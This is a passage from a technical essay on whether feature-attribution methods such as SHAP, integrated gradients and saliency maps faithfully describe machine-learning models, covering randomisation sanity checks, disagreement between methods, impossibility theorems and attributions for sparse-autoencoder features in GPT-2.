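Later work showed that failures are also hard to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. It used images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation, but noted that the outcome depends on how the experimenter randomises the parameters.

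Another objection is to the order of randomisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) as demonstrating that starting at the top preserves the structure of the input and the scale of the activations, so two maps can stay deceptively similar. *Playing the network backward* still runs the test, but leaves out one of the original similarity measures for this reason.

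*FedXCrop* (2026) used 40 images of apple leaves to test a network that recognises crop diseases. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that image structure determines much of its map. But SmoothGrad is a best linear fit to the network it explains, so its map must depend on that network. When only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers keep their learned filters, so the network's output may still be most sensitive to the same pixels. The maps from before and after randomization could then be similar because the two networks are similar in this respect.

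That reply is less convincing when the map doesn't change. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from SplitLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the last three layers of an image network were randomized. Those layers determine which patterns count towards which class, so a map that explains a class score should change when they do.

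The tests can therefore expose a method that ignores large parts of a model, but showing that g matches f requires comparing their outputs directly on fresh samples from the neighbourhood. The experiments on interactions in language models did this by measuring the share of variance that each surrogate explained.

### How much the methods disagree

If several methods all matched the model in the same sense, they should agree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They first asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement. Most looked at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

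The extent of disagreement varied greatly with the data and the pair of methods.

| Data | Methods | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal-risk records with 7 features | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple people |
| News sentences | Most pairs | Less than 10 percent of the top 11 words were the same and in the same position |
| Photographs divided into superpixels | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
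| Photographs scored by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

On the criminal-risk records, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The first group corresponds to slopes per unit and the second to the effects of moving a feature from its baseline, which can differ even for a linear model. The disagreement therefore shows that an analyst can't treat the methods as interchangeable, but not that either group mismatches the model.

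In practice, people have little to guide them when explanations disagree. Of the 25 data scientists, 21 said they often ran into such disagreements. Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people from universities and companies. In 86 percent of the responses, people either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

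Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that their explanations are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. Methods can also share an error, such as giving black pixels a score of zero because they use a black baseline.

### What a complete score cannot reveal about small changes

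Even if an explanation matches the model perfectly on masked inputs, it may not support the user's conclusion. Masking replaces a feature with its baseline value, but the analyst in the credit example wants to know the effect of a somewhat higher income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what can be learned from attributions about changes like this, where one feature moves within a limited range around its current value.

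They treat the user as a statistician who sees only the attribution scores and uses them to test a hypothesis, for instance that the output rises with income, against an alternative, for instance that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models the user considers possible. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1.

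The theorem covers methods that are both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such method, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, however the scores are read.

They make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline has some probability of falling outside the range the user asks about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to include, for whatever behaviour the user wants to detect near x, models that show this behaviour and continue outside the range as a piecewise linear function with two pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

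Three models with a single feature u show how the proof works. The input is u = 1 and the baseline is u = 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of u | Slope near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3u, 2 − u) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| min(u, 9u − 4) | −4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The first two models have the same score, but raising u increases the output of one and decreases the output of the other. The first and last models are identical for every u above 0.5, yet their scores are 1 and 5. Linearity extends the argument to models that are sums of one-feature functions, because each feature gets the score of its own function.

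The explanation model g is exact in all three cases because there are only two masks and g equals f on both. So g can match f on every mask whichever answer to the user's question is correct. Under the no-free-lunch theorem for local fits, the mismatch can lie far from x, but here it lies in the range the user asked about.

### Gradients as an exception

The slopes in the last column do distinguish the rising model from the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient, which is not complete, can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. Their statement is too strong because it fixes the size of the changes before the model is known. If changes of up to 0.1 are allowed, for example, the gradient at u = 1 cannot distinguish a model that always returns 0 from the model 20·(u − 1)². Both have a slope of zero there, but moving u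 by 0.1 raises the second model's output to 0.2. The result holds if the range of changes can be made small enough for each model, or if all the models share a limit on their curvature.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider average performance. They take models of the form a·uⁿ − u, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score at u = 1 has a different sign from the slope in at least a quarter of the models.

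### Experiments on trained networks

To test whether training produces only networks for which the scores are informative, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test inputs per network. The first task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature gives a higher average output, which matters for recourse (advice on how to obtain a better decision). The second was to tell whether the output varies unusually strongly with the feature, which matters for detecting reliance on features that should be irrelevant. They determined the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recording the outputs.

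SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data are simpler than those trained on images, so a slope describes them over a wider range.

The recourse results partly reflect the experiment's assumption that a high score means raising the feature helps. The tables had been centred, so a baseline of zero was each feature's average. In a linear model with a weight of 2, integrated gradients then gives a feature value of 1 a score of 2 and a feature value of −1 a score of −2, although raising the feature increases the output in both cases. With each feature's minimum as the baseline, the feature value is never below the baseline, so the sign of the score matches the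 sign of the weight. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline. The theorem avoids this weakness because it covers every way of interpreting the scores, including dividing them by the distance from the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the danger with a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome. A criterion is either applied or dropped, so this case doesn't meet Bilodeau and colleagues' assumption that features are continuous. The inference is still unsafe, because in the earlier exclusive-or example both features have a Shapley value of zero, but removing either changes the output.

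### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues set a weaker requirement. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's outputs on a random sample of other inputs. Besides their results on gradients, they prove that SHAP with interventional removal is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth if the data have a positive density everywhere.

The proof relies on SHAP running the model only on inputs that mix values from x with values from the data. Apart from the average output, the scores therefore depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. A random sample from continuous data almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each sampled input in its own tiny region and give it any output without changing the scores at x.

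The result holds even for sums of single-feature functions, f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd), where each function is a tree of unlimited depth. This is the most favourable case for SHAP, because each score is exactly fi(xi) minus the average of fi, and g equals the masked output for every mask. But if an applicant earns 30,000 dollars, the income score gives only the value of the income function at 30,000. Without a limit on how fast that function can change, its value at 31,000 could be anything.

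Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of SHAP explanations remains uninformative for these trees, and that the same is true of gradients for differentiable functions. But their theorems concern what a user can rule out with certainty, and leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable.

SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, but being informative is a weak requirement. The proof relies on a sample large enough to use up all of a tree's leaves, and a tree with ten levels of splits has up to 1,024. An explanation that rules out one pattern of outputs on a sample of that size may have no practical use. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

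### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

An analyst may also want to draw a conclusion about the data, or about models of a certain type, instead of one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about this case. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and three requirements:

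- **Faithful:** the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in the model.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output.

The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two trained models order some pair of features in opposite ways. A stable and complete ranking must put the same feature of that pair first for both models, so it contradicts the scores of one of them.

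The argument assumes that two such models exist, a premise called the Rashomon property. This premise follows when correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone is not enough, since one of two correlated features may be the better predictor in every training run. Still, the premise often holds in practice. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent.

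"Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the attribution scores. A ranking can meet this definition even if the scores have nothing to do with the model's behaviour, so the theorem doesn't address whether attributions describe a model correctly. It also doesn't rule out an accurate ranking for a single model, because explaining one model doesn't require stability. If retraining makes a lender's model rely on debt instead of income, the explanation should change.

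Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 independently trained models and reporting any ties between features. This average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but may not describe the one model that a lender uses.

The impossibility results are easy to confuse. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what users can infer from methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

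### Attributions inside a language model

The gap between an attribution score and the conclusion drawn from it also appears when the features are internal to a model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features because many of them respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores for such features predict the effect of changing them.

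They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a dictionary of 32,768 features for one of its middle layers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the active features to predict whether a film-review sentence is positive, and applied SHAP and other methods to it. They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the relative probability of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

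The table gives rank correlations across 116 features. Those marked with an asterisk remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |

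SHAP scores weakly tracked the size of the effects and did not track their direction, while the plain weights of the linear probe did track direction. With the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace testing interventions.

Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for the failure on direction than a fault in SHAP. Each score in the table is an average over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, here taken over 100 background sentences. The average score is therefore the weight times the difference between the feature's averages over the two sets of sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly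 sampling noise. For example, if the weight is 2 and the feature averages 0.28 over the 2,000 sentences and 0.30 over the background sentences, the score is −0.04. A different background sample with an average of 0.26 would change the score to 0.04, even though the weight is still 2.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem and did better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features one by one in 100 sentences, the correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the sentence's own SHAP scores and −0.31 for the averaged ones. A correlation of 0.14 is still low, but the scores explain the probe, whereas the effects are in GPT-2. The probe may use information that is present in that layer of GPT-2 but does not affect its next-word prediction. In that case, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe would give wrong predictions about GPT-2.

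They also edited sentences so that the source of the sentiment was known. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79 percent of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52 percent of the time, close to chance. A user could therefore overlook the effect of a deletion more easily than that of an addition.

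### Ways to support a conclusion

The negative theorems all assume that the user knows little about the model. When f is linear, its weights and one prediction determine every other output. Limits on a network's curvature or a tree's depth also help if the user knows them. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. People can read a shallow tree without an explanation, but not a smooth neural network, so a guarantee of smoothness seems more valuable than a limit on depth.

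For more complicated models, whoever supplies an explanation can at least state which altered inputs it is meant to cover. If they state this neighbourhood and the removal rule, other people can draw new samples and measure the error of g. This tests the claimed match, but a good result supports conclusions only about inputs of the same kind. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions.

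Testing the conclusion itself is often better. For example, one can check whether a model that reads X-rays relies on a hospital's watermark by altering the watermark and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random trials of this kind work if the limit on how fast the output can change is known. In their example, the watermark covers ten pixels, and the test is whether changing them by up to 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs detect such a dependence more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but testing a single feature takes only a handful.

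Direct tests matter most when the person supplying an explanation has an interest in the outcome, because people can build models whose attributions hide what the models rely on. Günther and colleagues still consider attributions a useful heuristic in exploratory work and debugging. An analyst can score thousands of features with little computation, then reserve the computationally intensive model runs for the few that look suspicious.
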